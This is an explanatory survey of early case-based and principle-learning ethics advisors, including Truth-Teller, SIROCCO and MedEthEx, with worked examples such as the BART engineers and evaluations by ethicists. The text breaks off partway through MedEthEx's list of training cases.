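# Early computer systems for reasoning about ethical cases

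## What were these systems, and what problem were they meant to solve?

From the mid-1990s to the early 2020s, a handful of research groups wrote computer programs to help engineers, health workers and students think through ethical cases. A typical program took a description of a dilemma and gave the person who had to decide a comparison with another case, a set of earlier decisions or, sometimes, a recommended action. Nearly all of these programs predate the language models behind today's chatbots, and few could read ordinary prose, so a person usually had to turn each case into facts, features or numbers first.

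The teaching text *Codes of conduct* recounts an example of the kind of problem these systems addressed. During the building of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), the San Francisco region's railway, three engineers doubted that the automatic train system they were working on was safe. From 1969 they put their doubts in memos to their managers, who told them not to make trouble. In 1971 they spoke in confidence to members of the board of directors, and in March 1972 they lost their jobs.

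The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, does not settle whether the engineers were right to go to the board. It requires engineers to hold the safety of the public paramount, but also to act as faithful agents of their employers. The word "paramount" helps only once everyone agrees that public safety is at stake, and in 1971, before the railway had carried any passengers, the engineers had only doubts. The code's wording does not specify how much doubt brings the duty into play, or whether the duty would extend beyond an engineer's own assignment if another team had designed the faulty part.

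Legal philosophers call this property of words open texture, meaning that a term's definition does not settle every case to which someone might apply it. H. L. A. Hart's well-known example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Longer definitions don't solve the problem. If "public safety" becomes "a substantial risk of serious injury to members of the public", people can argue about "substantial" and "serious" instead. Some of the NSPE's terms are even more open. Its sixth canon requires engineers to conduct themselves "honorably, responsibly, ethically, and lawfully", which doesn't help an engineer determine what is ethical.

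One response is to define a principle by its applications instead of looking for a better formula, which philosophers call an extensional definition. The meaning of "hold public safety paramount" then comes from the cases decided under it and the facts that made it apply in each. Engineering has an unusually good supply of such cases. The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has published opinions on engineers' dilemmas for some sixty years, and *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) puts its public database at over 600 cases. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, based his account of engineering principles on the board's decisions. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) extends his approach in a tool that uses language models.

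An extensional definition, however, covers only the cases already decided, so each new case has to be decided by its resemblance to them. The builders therefore needed an account of how to compare cases, and moral philosophy already had a long-standing one.

### Reasoning from settled cases

Casuistry is moral reasoning by analogy from paradigm cases, on which most observers readily agree, to harder ones. In *The New Casuistry* (1999), Paul Tremblay, a law professor who wanted lawyers to adopt casuistry, contrasts it with the more familiar picture, in which one deduces a verdict from a moral theory and the facts of the case. A casuist need not decide whether she is a Kantian or a utilitarian, and may correctly judge one case by its consequences and another by a duty.

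Casuistry had a bad name for a long time. Tremblay quotes a 1945 encyclopedia of religion that gives the word a second meaning, which includes quibbling and sophistry and is associated with the Jesuits. Albert Jonsen, who trained as a Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin did the most to restore its reputation. Their history, *The Abuse of Casuistry*, appeared in 1988. Medical ethicists took up the method first, which makes sense because clinicians already learn from cases and rarely have time to debate theory.

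For a programmer, the attraction was that some casuists had written down steps. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, quote a five-step procedure from the medical ethicist Carson Strong. Applied to the BART engineers, it would run roughly like this:

1. Identify the principles and the duties of the role: public safety, loyalty to the employer.
2. List the possible actions: keep writing memos, go to the board, go to the newspapers, resign.
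3. Find the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ, such as how strong the evidence is and whether the managers have had a fair chance to respond.
4. For each action, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would clearly be justified, and name the principle that justifies it.
5. Work out which paradigm the present case is closest to.

The third step is the difficult one, because any two cases resemble each other in countless ways and someone has to decide which resemblances matter. A defender of the managers could pick out different factors and arrive at a different paradigm. Strong advises comparing the case with others of its type, which helps, but a program can compare only the features its builders have enabled it to represent.

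McLaren and his co-author Kevin Ashley call ethics and law "weak analytic domains", meaning fields in which people must justify their decisions by argument and cannot prove them by deduction. McLaren later wrote in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) that ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily in a formal, deductive way, which makes standard logical tools a poor fit for programming ethical reasoning. He also could not rely on an agreed ethical theory, because philosophers do not have one.

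Ashley already had a program, HYPO, that worked in such a field. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes how HYPO applied case-based reasoning to American trade-secret law. Case-based reasoning means handling a new problem by retrieving earlier cases, comparing them with it and reusing their decisions. HYPO indexed its precedents by "dimensions", which are clusters of facts that strengthen or weaken one side. One dimension was the number of outsiders who had learned the secret, since a larger number weakened the owner's claim. HYPO ranked the precedents by the dimensions they shared with a new dispute, then laid out a short argument for each side. In the worked example, a maker of power packs for automatic doors accuses a competitor of taking its secrets. For the competitor, HYPO cites a case that a company lost after disclosing its secret to outsiders. HYPO's reply for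 the plaintiff is that the company in that case had told 100 outsiders, while the plaintiff told only a handful, and that another company had won after telling 6,000. The competitor's rebuttal is that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret. HYPO could also propose a change to the facts, in this example that the handful had made the same promise, and show how much it would strengthen the plaintiff's case.

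HYPO did not declare a winner, because Ashley and Rissland thought that fields such as law seldom have one right answer, only better and worse arguments. Ashley and McLaren kept this view when they built programs for ethics. But a trade-secret precedent counts because a judge decided it and later judges must take it into account, whereas most moral cases have no judge. The NSPE's board is about as close as applied ethics comes to a court, which largely explains why engineering suited the method so well.

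### Reasoning from duties that conflict

A second group instead used cases to extract a general principle that a machine could then apply. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the work of this group, made up of the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen. They had begun with the ethical theory that most resembles arithmetic, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. Their program Jeremy asked the user how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that result was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplied the two numbers for each person, so a somewhat unpleasant but very likely result counted as −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. It then added up the products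 and chose the action with the highest total.

The sums gave no trouble. The theory did, because with suitable numbers it permits killing one person to save five, and most ethicists reject a theory with that result. So the team turned to W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties and no master principle above them. He called them prima facie duties: each holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. His list has seven:

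- fidelity (keeping promises and agreements)
- reparation (making up for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude (returning favours)
- justice (treating people as they deserve)
- beneficence (bringing about the most good)
- nonmaleficence (causing the least harm)
- self-improvement (developing one's own abilities)

Ross's theory of prima facie duties fits the BART case much better than Jeremy's arithmetic does. Fidelity to the employer conflicts with nonmaleficence towards future passengers, and both are real duties. Ross gives no procedure for deciding between them and leaves that to judgement. Anderson and colleagues object that a person can then rationalise anything by calling the convenient duty the strongest. They add that the theory risks being inconsistent, because an action may be right under one duty and wrong under another. Ross can fairly reply that a prima facie duty is never a final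 verdict. The objection about the missing procedure is harder to answer, and it is decisive for a programmer, who needs a procedure to implement.

The team narrowed the problem for their first advisor by moving to medicine. The dominant approach there was principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It keeps Ross's beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice and adds respect for autonomy, the patient's right to decide about her own treatment. Four duties are easier to handle than seven, and the team judged that medical ethicists agree on particular cases more often than ethicists in other applied fields do. But Beauchamp and Childress don't provide a decision procedure either.

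To fill the gap, the team adapted John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves moving back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles until the two fit. They first collected dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer. A learning program then searched for a principle that reproduced those answers. The team tested the principle on further cases and corrected it wherever it conflicted with the ethicists' intuitions.

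This is only half of Rawls's method, in which judgements can be revised too. A person who finds a principle convincing enough may conclude that she was wrong about a case. In the builders' version, the experts' verdicts stay fixed and only the principle changes. Such a system can make a consensus explicit, and perhaps extend it to cases nobody has considered, but it cannot discover that the consensus is mistaken. The builders openly accepted a related limit, which is that the program cannot learn from cases on which the experts disagree.

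### The systems in order

The programs fall roughly into five kinds: programs that compared cases, programs that retrieved them, teaching software, two programs that learned principles, and programs that advised clinicians. There were also two experiments.

- Truth-Teller (1995), by McLaren and Ashley, compared pairs of short stories about whether to tell the truth.
- SIROCCO, which McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, introduced four years later, retrieved decided engineering cases and provisions of the code that might bear on a new case.
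- Teaching software, from about 2000 onwards, led students through the stages of an ethical decision and left the decision to them.
- MedEthEx (2006), by the Andersons and Armen, learned a principle from ethicists' verdicts on patients who refuse treatment.
- GenEth (2014), also by the Andersons, learned principles in dialogue with an ethicist, who helped to supply the relevant features along the way.
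- METHAD (2022), by a group in Munich, advised on clinical cases using the principles of Beauchamp and Childress.

The two experiments were less about giving advice. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify moral cases without giving it any principles. MoralDM (2008), from Northwestern University, modelled how people choose in moral dilemmas, partly by drawing analogies with earlier stories.

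These builders did not start out as a field. Truth-Teller had existed for ten years when the main American society for AI research held a symposium on "machine ethics" in autumn 2005. The contents list (AAAI, 2005) has nineteen papers, seven of which mention robots or robotics in their titles. The others include McLaren's paper on lessons from his two programs and a paper on implementing two ethical theories. In summer 2006, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran a special issue under the same name, with articles by McLaren and by the Andersons and Armen. Allen, Wallach and Smit's article in that issue, *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), described an emerging field that aims to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They opened with the philosophers' runaway trolley, which will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one, and then asked how a driverless train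 should choose.

### Why advice came first

*Machine Ethics* (2011), the Andersons' own collection, defines the field as developing ethics for machines, as distinct from ethics for the people who use them. A train that chooses whom to hit fits this definition, but an advisory program, such as one that helps an engineer read old board decisions, fits it awkwardly because a person still makes the decision.

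The Andersons and Armen saw advisors as the sensible first step towards machines that act on ethical principles, and they gave four practical reasons for starting there in their 2006 article. An advisor can serve one group of people in a limited range of situations, which makes the task smaller. The public will probably accept a machine that advises sooner than one that acts. The user can supply the information the program needs. Ethicists still disagree about some dilemmas, and an advisor can identify these cases and leave the decision to the user.

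Asking users for the facts avoids a serious engineering problem, but it also leaves much of the ethical work to them. A nurse who has to enter whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous must make one of the hardest judgements in the case before the program starts.

Susan Leigh Anderson gave another reason, which she considered more important than these. To build a machine that acts on moral principles, people would first have to settle the moral status of machines, because that determines whether the machine should include its own interests in its calculations. This question doesn't arise for a system that advises people on how to treat other people.

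All of this treats advice as a step toward something else, but not everyone in the field agreed. Anderson and Anderson list McLaren among the contributors who were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

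## How did Truth-Teller compare two dilemmas about telling the truth?

For each pair of stories about telling the truth, Truth-Teller wrote a few paragraphs of English on how the two dilemmas were alike and how they differed. Most of the stories McLaren and Ashley describe are fairly ordinary. In the pair they use to explain the program, Victor is a young lawyer with his own business whose client needs a complex transaction, and he must decide whether to tell the client that he has never handled one like it. Terry coaches a little league team and discovers halfway through the season that Sammie, the star player, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

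McLaren and Ashley did not design the program to answer either question. Carson Strong's casuistic procedure has five steps, and the program covered only the kind of comparison that the last one requires. They wanted it to judge whether the same reason applies more strongly in one case than in another. For example, Victor and Terry both have reasons of fairness for speaking up, but Victor would be speaking to his own client and Terry would be protecting children on other teams. A list of shared features would miss that difference.

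### Turning a story into data

Truth-Teller could not read the stories. Someone first had to code each one as a network of linked items in LOOM, a language for representing knowledge, and the program worked only on the network. A network contained four kinds of item:

- **Actors.** These are the truth teller, who has to decide, the truth receiver, who would hear the truth, and anyone else the decision would affect.
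- **Relationships between the actors.** The program had a hierarchy of about 80, such as family and commercial ties, with broader types such as "high trust" and "authority" above them.
- **Possible actions.** One is always to tell the truth and another is some way of not telling it, either lying or keeping silent. Some stories have a third option. Rick, who knows that his father is having an affair, could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.
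- **Reasons for each action,** with the people who would benefit.

The reasons also formed a hierarchy, with every specific reason under one of four general ones: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley drew these four from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Each reason had three properties that the program used later. Its criticality was how serious the consequences were. It was altruistic if it benefited someone other than the truth teller, and principled if an ethical principle supported it. A reason could be neither altruistic nor principled and still count, because the builders wanted the program to tell selfish reasons from selfless ones.

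Victor's and Terry's reasons looked like this once coded:

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to know that he is inexperienced; the client's right to information as a consumer; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; upholding the rules of the game for the players on other teams |
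| For keeping silent | Money; professional status | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

Preparing this table already required a good deal of ethical judgement. Terry's story doesn't mention anyone he might tell, but the coded version makes the league authority the truth receiver. Another coder might have had him speak to Sammie's parents first, which would have made it a different dilemma.

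### From matched reasons to paragraphs

The program worked in four phases. In the first, alignment, it matched the actions in the two stories and looked for similar reasons behind them. None of Victor's reasons for telling the truth is identical to one of Terry's, but the client's two rights to information and Terry's reason to uphold the rules all come under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program recorded an abstract match. It found another among the reasons for staying silent, because Victor's money and status and Terry's competitive advantage all come under producing benefit. Terry's wish to set an example of honesty had no counterpart in Victor's story, so the program marked it as a distinction.

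The second phase, qualification, dealt with strength. The program first tagged each reason within its own story. These are the tags on the two fairness reasons that it would compare:

| | Victor: disclose his inexperience | Terry: uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Average | Average |
| Trust | High | Average |
| Duty | High | Average |
| Principled | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

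The trust and duty tags came from the relationships between the people involved. A client relies on a professional adviser, whereas a coach doesn't usually have a high-trust or high-duty relationship with players on other teams. Victor's reason counted as principled because the builders had linked it to the principle that professionals should disclose their inexperience to people who depend on them. Its criticality was average because the story mentions no grave consequences.

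The program then compared the tags across the two stories. It treated one reason as stronger than another if its consequences were more critical, or if it had a better tag for at least one of trust, duty, altruism, and principle and a worse tag for none of them. Victor's reason is stronger because it has better tags for trust and duty and ties on the rest.

This rule needs no numerical weights. If one reason involved more trust and another were more altruistic, with equal criticality, the program would rank neither above the other. That is sensible when there is no agreed way to weigh such considerations against each other. Read literally, though, the published rule can count each of two reasons as stronger than the other. This happens when one reason has graver consequences while the other has the better tags for trust and duty and ties on the other two.

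The program also compared the reasons for an action as a group. Principles support both of Terry's reasons for telling the truth but not Victor's hope of future goodwill, so the program tagged telling the truth as fully principled only in Terry's case.

In the third phase, marshalling, the program chose what to put into the comparison. It first assigned the pair to one of five contexts:

1. The dilemmas are comparable because the stories share similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
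2. The dilemmas are comparable because both have critical consequences.
3. The stories share similar reasons for one of the two choices but not for the other.
4. The dilemmas are not comparable because no similar reasons support the same choice.
5. The dilemmas are not comparable because the consequences are much more critical in one.

Victor's and Terry's dilemmas belong in the first context because both have fairness on one side and benefit on the other. Here the program listed the similarities first, then gave one argument that Victor had the stronger reasons to tell the truth and another that Terry did. The shared fairness reason therefore appears twice in the output, first as a similarity and then as a difference in strength.

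The last phase, interpretation, turned the selected material into prose. Each context had its own section of an augmented transition network, a kind of flow chart for generating language. The program followed a path through the chart and produced roughly one sentence at each step.

The resulting text begins with the statement that the two men "are faced with similar dilemmas" and a list of the reasons they share. It makes one point for Victor, that fairness is a stronger reason in his case because of the trust and duty between him and his client. It makes four points for Terry: he can set an example for children, the competitive advantage he would lose "is probably small", his reasons for honesty are fully principled, and they are purely altruistic. The point about competitive advantage is surprising because Sammie is the star player.

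The last two points both depend on Victor's hope of goodwill. If the coder had left that reason out, all of Victor's remaining reasons for honesty would be principled and altruistic, and both of Terry's advantages would disappear. So adding a reason for Victor to tell the truth made his case for honesty look weaker compared with Terry's. This might be defensible in a comparison of how admirable the two men's motives are, but the question in each story is what the man should do. The comparison also omits the possible harm to Victor's client, even though many readers would consider it the main reason for him to speak up and Terry's story has no similar reason.

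The context strongly affected the program's output. The same coded version of Victor's story produced a quite different comparison when it was paired with Josh's story instead of Terry's. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer at large, who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives. Here the program applied the fifth context. Its text begins with the difference in consequences, describes Josh's as "life critical" and concludes that the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It then gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, followed by Victor's much less critical reasons on both sides. It doesn't weigh the two men's grounds for honesty against each other, which would have been absurd.

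### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley asked five people, whom they describe as professional ethicists, to grade the program's texts: Reidar Lie, James Nelson, Carson Strong, Matt Keefer and Ross Parham. At least two had connections to the work or to Ashley. Strong had written the procedure that partly inspired the work, and a year later Keefer and Ashley co-wrote *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* (Ashley and Keefer, 1996), which examined how school pupils and ethics graduate students analyse similar dilemmas.

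In the first experiment, the graders read 22 comparisons. The program had written 20 of them, about randomly selected pairs of cases, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written one each. The graders knew that the set contained both human and computer texts, but not which were which or how many of each. They were told to grade the texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance.

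Each text received three grades from 1 to 10, for reasonableness, completeness and context sensitivity. For reasonableness, 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed" and 10 meant very reasonable and sophisticated. Completeness ran from totally inadequate and shallow to comprehensive and deep, and context sensitivity from very insensitive to very sensitive and perceptive.

In the second experiment the graders read five more texts by the program. All five compared Victor's case with another, and they included the comparisons with Terry and Josh. This time the graders gave one set of marks to the whole group. The mean scores in the two experiments were as follows:

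| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Human writers, two texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, five comparisons with Victor, graded together | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than the program's, but much of that lead came from one of them. It had the highest mean of all 22 texts on every scale, with 9.0 for reasonableness and 8.8 on the other two. The averages imply that the other human text scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, much closer to the program's typical marks. Two of the program's twenty texts scored higher than this second human text on all three scales.

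McLaren and Ashley accept that their human sample was too small, and two human texts cannot show how far the program was from ordinary human performance. They also point out that the humans and the program did not compare the same pairs of cases, so an easier pair could account for part of any difference. They thought a stricter design was premature because they mainly wanted to know whether the program's texts were within the human range and how to improve them. They conclude that the program was "somewhat successful", making mostly reasonable comparisons that were not as good as those of humans.

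Context sensitivity was the program's lowest score in the first experiment and its highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the graders could see the program adapting once they had read several comparisons involving the same case. That is plausible, since a single comparison can't show how the program would have compared Victor's case with a different one. But the second experiment also used different pairs and a different grading method, and either could have caused the change in the mean score, which was less than a point.

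In both experiments, experts rated how good the comparisons were. Nobody had to use a comparison to make a decision, so the scores don't show whether reading one would help a person in Victor's position.

### What the program could not do

In their comments, several graders objected that the program treated every assumption in a story as fixed and never generated "what if" variations. HYPO could already generate them for legal disputes, and McLaren and Ashley considered adding a similar ability. They thought it would require a more elaborate representation of actors, actions and reasons.

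Graders also tended to question the abstract matches. One doubted that professional status and financial gain belong together as "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley suggest that their hierarchy may have lacked a more specific category, such as selfish benefits at work, or that people may usually look for exact matches in ethical dilemmas. The second explanation would be a more serious problem for the program, because its comparison of Victor and Terry depended on abstract matches.

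The program was also limited to the options in the coded story. Victor's only options were disclosure and silence, although a real lawyer might ask an experienced colleague for help. Truth-Teller could consider an untried alternative if the coder had included one, as in Rick's case, but it couldn't generate one.

Truth-Teller didn't reach decisions either, leaving the user to weigh the reasons. For Victor and Terry, it listed the reasons on each side. In the Josh comparison, it gave only reasons against telling the murderer where Judy lives, but it still didn't conclude that Josh should keep quiet.

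The coded stories recorded people, relationships, options and reasons, but not what anyone had decided or whether the decision was right, so none of them could serve as the kind of settled case a casuist reasons from. Truth-Teller could show that Victor's dilemma resembled Terry's, but Terry's was unresolved too, so Victor could not take an answer from it. The program also did not search for a helpful precedent, because it only compared the two cases it was given. McLaren and Ashley's next program, SIROCCO, worked with cases that an ethics board had already decided.

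## How did SIROCCO use past decisions to give meaning to an engineering code?

SIROCCO took a description of a new engineering dilemma and suggested provisions of the NSPE's code that might apply to it, along with relevant cases that the society's Board of Ethical Review had already decided. The name stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes.

### The board and its opinions

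NSPE created the board in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code applies to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, all of whom are licensed, and the board's archive now holds more than 650 opinions. A program that uses this archive to give meaning to the code is relying on a small group within the profession. The board has no seats for passengers and tenants, whose safety is often at stake.

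Rauch and Weber, whose language-model tool ProEthica works on the same archive, note that a decided case includes the ethical questions and the board's analysis as well as the story and the verdict. The analysis was the valuable part for SIROCCO because it explains which provisions the board relied on and can cite earlier cases.

Anyone can search the archive by subject, keyword, year or section of the code, but to search by section, an engineer needs some idea of which section matters. One of the BART engineers might have looked under safety, loyalty to employers or both, and choosing between them was a large part of his problem. SIROCCO started from the facts of the case instead.

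### How an opinion gives meaning to a rule

McLaren and Ashley studied hundreds of these opinions and proposed, in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, that the board was gradually defining its principles extensionally. Each time the board explained a decision, it linked an abstract provision to the particular facts that made the provision apply. McLaren and Ashley called this operationalizing the principle, and they identified a number of techniques the board used to do it.

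Suppose an engineer calculates that a footbridge will fail under a heavy crowd. She tells her client, who orders her to keep quiet, and she does. The board decides that she should have told the city.

If the opinion only cited the duty to hold public safety paramount, a later reader would learn little about what the duty requires. If it also explains that the duty to go further arose when the client refused to act on a known danger, it ties the provision to specific facts, and a later engineer can check whether her own case contains similar ones. The opinion might add that the duty to the public overrides the duty of confidentiality on these facts, which helps show how the two provisions interact. It might also distinguish an earlier case in which the defect was unsightly but harmless.

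The next client may promise to act and then delay for a year. The footbridge opinion doesn't settle whether a long delay counts as a refusal, but it gives the engineer something definite to argue about, and a later opinion may settle the point. The provision's meaning therefore develops as the archive grows, but it also reflects the archive's gaps and any mistakes the board has made.

SIROCCO used the links that the board itself had made between rules and facts, whereas HYPO had compared disputes along dimensions. This gave SIROCCO's suggestions a better basis than a programmer's opinion of what matters in engineering ethics, although people still had to convert the material into a form the program could process.

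### From a chronology to a list of suggestions

McLaren and Ashley designed a limited language for describing the facts of a case as a chronology, which they wanted to be expressive enough for a wide range of dilemmas. They also built a web tool for entering cases, partly to make different people's descriptions more consistent. A restricted language helps because a program can't easily match "her boss brushed her off" with "management declined to pursue the matter" unless someone has described both events in the same terms. However, the program can't compare any detail that the language cannot express.

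The language also recorded the order of events, which can matter a great deal in ethics. An engineer who goes to a newspaper after her managers have ignored three warnings has acted differently from one who goes to the newspaper first and warns her managers afterwards, even though the events are the same.

SIROCCO then searched the archive in two stages. The first quickly compared surface features to narrow the archive to a manageable number of candidates. This kind of search can produce poor matches. For the BART case, it might select a dispute in which a railway engineer wrote memos about his pay and lost his job. Many of the events are the same, but nobody's safety is at risk.

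The second stage compared the structure of the cases, asking which fact in one played the same part as which fact in the other. The BART engineers' story and the invented footbridge case could line up like this:

| BART | Footbridge |
|---|---|
| Engineers doubt that the train system is safe | Engineer calculates that the bridge will fail under a crowd |
| They warn their managers | She warns her client |
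| The managers tell them not to make trouble | The client orders her to keep quiet |
| They speak to members of the board of directors | She tells nobody else |
| They lose their jobs | No counterpart |

Trying every possible alignment of two cases takes a lot of computation. Two chronologies of ten facts each can be paired one to one in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and a real comparison must also allow for facts with no counterpart. SIROCCO used A* search, a standard method for finding a good solution without examining them all. A* builds sets of pairings piece by piece and scores each partial set by how badly the paired facts fit. It adds an estimate of how much the remaining pairings will increase that score, and always extends the partial set with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete set that A* selects is as good as any other.

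After matching cases, SIROCCO could use what the board had attached to them. In the illustration, the footbridge opinion ties the safety provision to a warning that the client rejected. The BART engineers' warning met a similar response, so both the safety provision and the footbridge case would be sensible suggestions. If the opinion also discussed confidentiality, the confidentiality provision might be worth considering too.

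The analogy is weakest in the first row of the table, because the footbridge engineer had a calculation while the BART engineers had doubts. SIROCCO left the decision to its user, so the engineer would still have had to judge whether doubts were enough. But the program would have found her a decided case with stronger evidence, and she could have asked whether the board's reasoning still held without evidence that strong.

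### Did the board's links improve the suggestions?

McLaren and Ashley first tested the initial retrieval stage on its own, including its sensitivity to small variations in the description of a case. It was sensible to check this early, because two careful people will rarely code the same story identically, and a program that gave them quite different precedents would be of little use.

The more important experiment concerned operationalization. McLaren and Ashley report that a program with information about how the board had linked rules to facts in earlier cases predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately than competing approaches without it. This supports at least a modest form of their hypothesis, that these links help predict which rules and precedents will matter in other cases. The links should not have helped if the board had cited provisions haphazardly.

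The result is less impressive as a comparison between programs. SIROCCO had extra information that people had extracted from the opinions, so it should have done better than methods that lacked it. Anyone building a practical tool would also need to know whether the improvement was worth the labour of extracting that information.

The claim is also comparative, and an engineer can't judge from a comparison alone how good the suggestions are. Suppose the board cited four provisions in a case, and two programs each suggest ten. The first program finds two of the four, and the second finds only one. The first has found twice as many, but it has missed half of what the board cited, and eight of its ten suggestions don't match the board's.

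It is harder to say whether those eight are bad suggestions. The board's citations are a convenient standard because experts chose them for their own purposes, not to help or hinder a program. But the board did not have to cite everything relevant. If five old cases support the same point, the board may cite only one, and if a program retrieves another of the five, that is not an error. The board also could not cite cases it had not yet decided, so a later and better precedent would count as an error unless the scoring allowed for it. A low score could therefore mean that a program retrieves many irrelevant cases, or that it finds useful cases the board left out. Someone who knows the field has to read the unmatched suggestions to find out which.

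I think missed citations are a more serious error than poor suggestions in an advisory tool, because a user can discard a poor suggestion but can't easily tell when a provision is missing. When the program failed to suggest a provision that the board had relied on, an engineer using the program might never consider it.

### The order of events did not help

McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, evaluated how much the chronologies' information about the order of events helped in finding relevant provisions and cases, and the results were negative.

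McLaren and Ashley still thought the approach would be useful for representing legal cases as narratives. A test of retrieval could easily fail to show a benefit in judging cases, because finding the relevant rules and deciding whether someone broke them are different tasks. Suppose the BART engineers had gone to the board of directors before telling their managers anything. Public safety and loyalty to the employer would still be the provisions to look up, and many of the same precedents would be worth reading. The order of events would matter afterwards, when somebody had to judge whether the engineers had given their managers a fair chance to respond.

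Another possible explanation is that the order of events was often predictable from the facts. Managers reject a warning after they receive it, so recording the sequence may have added little information beyond the two events. Neither explanation casts doubt on the rest of the representation, but the negative result is a reason not to collect detailed timings just to improve a search.

Some newer evidence suggests that structured descriptions still help with retrieval. Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports that ProEthica's structured case descriptions recovered the boards' cited precedents at higher rates than a baseline that compared sections of text by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). ProEthica's descriptions combine nine kinds of component, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution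 of McLaren's operationalizations. It also uses the boards' own citations as the standard, which leaves the same uncertainty about relevant cases that the boards did not mention.

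## How did MedEthEx learn a medical ethics principle from four cases?

MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, recommended an action, while SIROCCO only found old decisions for the engineer to weigh. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents the system as a prototype advisor for health workers facing one type of dilemma. A learning program worked out its decision rule from four examples, and the rule is only four lines long, so a reader can check it by hand.

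### Jeremy and W.D.

The team had already written a program for each of two ethical theories. They judged a theory by whether it was internally consistent, whether it gave an answer in every dilemma, whether people could follow it, and whether its answers agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

The first program was Jeremy, the utilitarian calculator. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) later called Bentham's theory ideally suited to this first attempt. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine might follow the theory better than a person, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every available action. In their view, the theory passes the first three tests and fails only on intuition.

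Suppose a patient refuses a drug because his religion forbids it. A user might estimate that accepting the refusal will very likely be very unpleasant for him (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6), and that another attempt at persuasion is somewhat likely to leave him somewhat better off (1 × 0.5 = 0.5). Jeremy would select persuasion, which has the higher score. The patient's right to decide about his own body counts in the sum only through how upset he would be.

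The second program, called W.D. after Ross's initials, applied Ross's prima facie duties instead. Such a theory can fail all four tests if it has no rule for conflicts between duties. The simplest rule is to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues concluded that such weights cannot express how duties relate to each other, and the cases they later used for MedEthEx support this conclusion.

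MedEthEx's developers kept part of utilitarianism. When they scored how far an action satisfied or violated a duty, they combined how intense the effect was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected into a single level.

### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx handled one dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and her patient, a competent adult, has refused it. She must either accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind, and she cannot force the treatment on him. The team used three of the four principles of principlism, leaving out justice.

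How a health care worker should respond depends largely on whether the patient's refusal is "fully autonomous". The patient must sufficiently understand the illness and the likely consequences of refusing. The decision must also be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear. A competent patient can still lack this understanding or freedom.

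Each of the two actions received one number for each duty:

| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Will probably prevent severe harm | Will probably improve quality of life significantly | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | Will probably prevent some harm | Will probably improve it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
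| 0 | No effect on harm | Neither action affects quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | Will probably lead to some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Will probably lead to severe preventable harm | Gives up a significant improvement | Not used |

The team's design for an advisor included an interface that would present questions about each duty and convert the user's answers into these levels.

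The four training cases were:

- **Antibiotic.** A patient has an infection that will probably kill him. He refuses the antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The health worker should accept.
- **Virus.** A patient refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms of a virus. He has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. She should accept, because so little is at stake.
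- **Chemotherapy.** A patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. She should try again.
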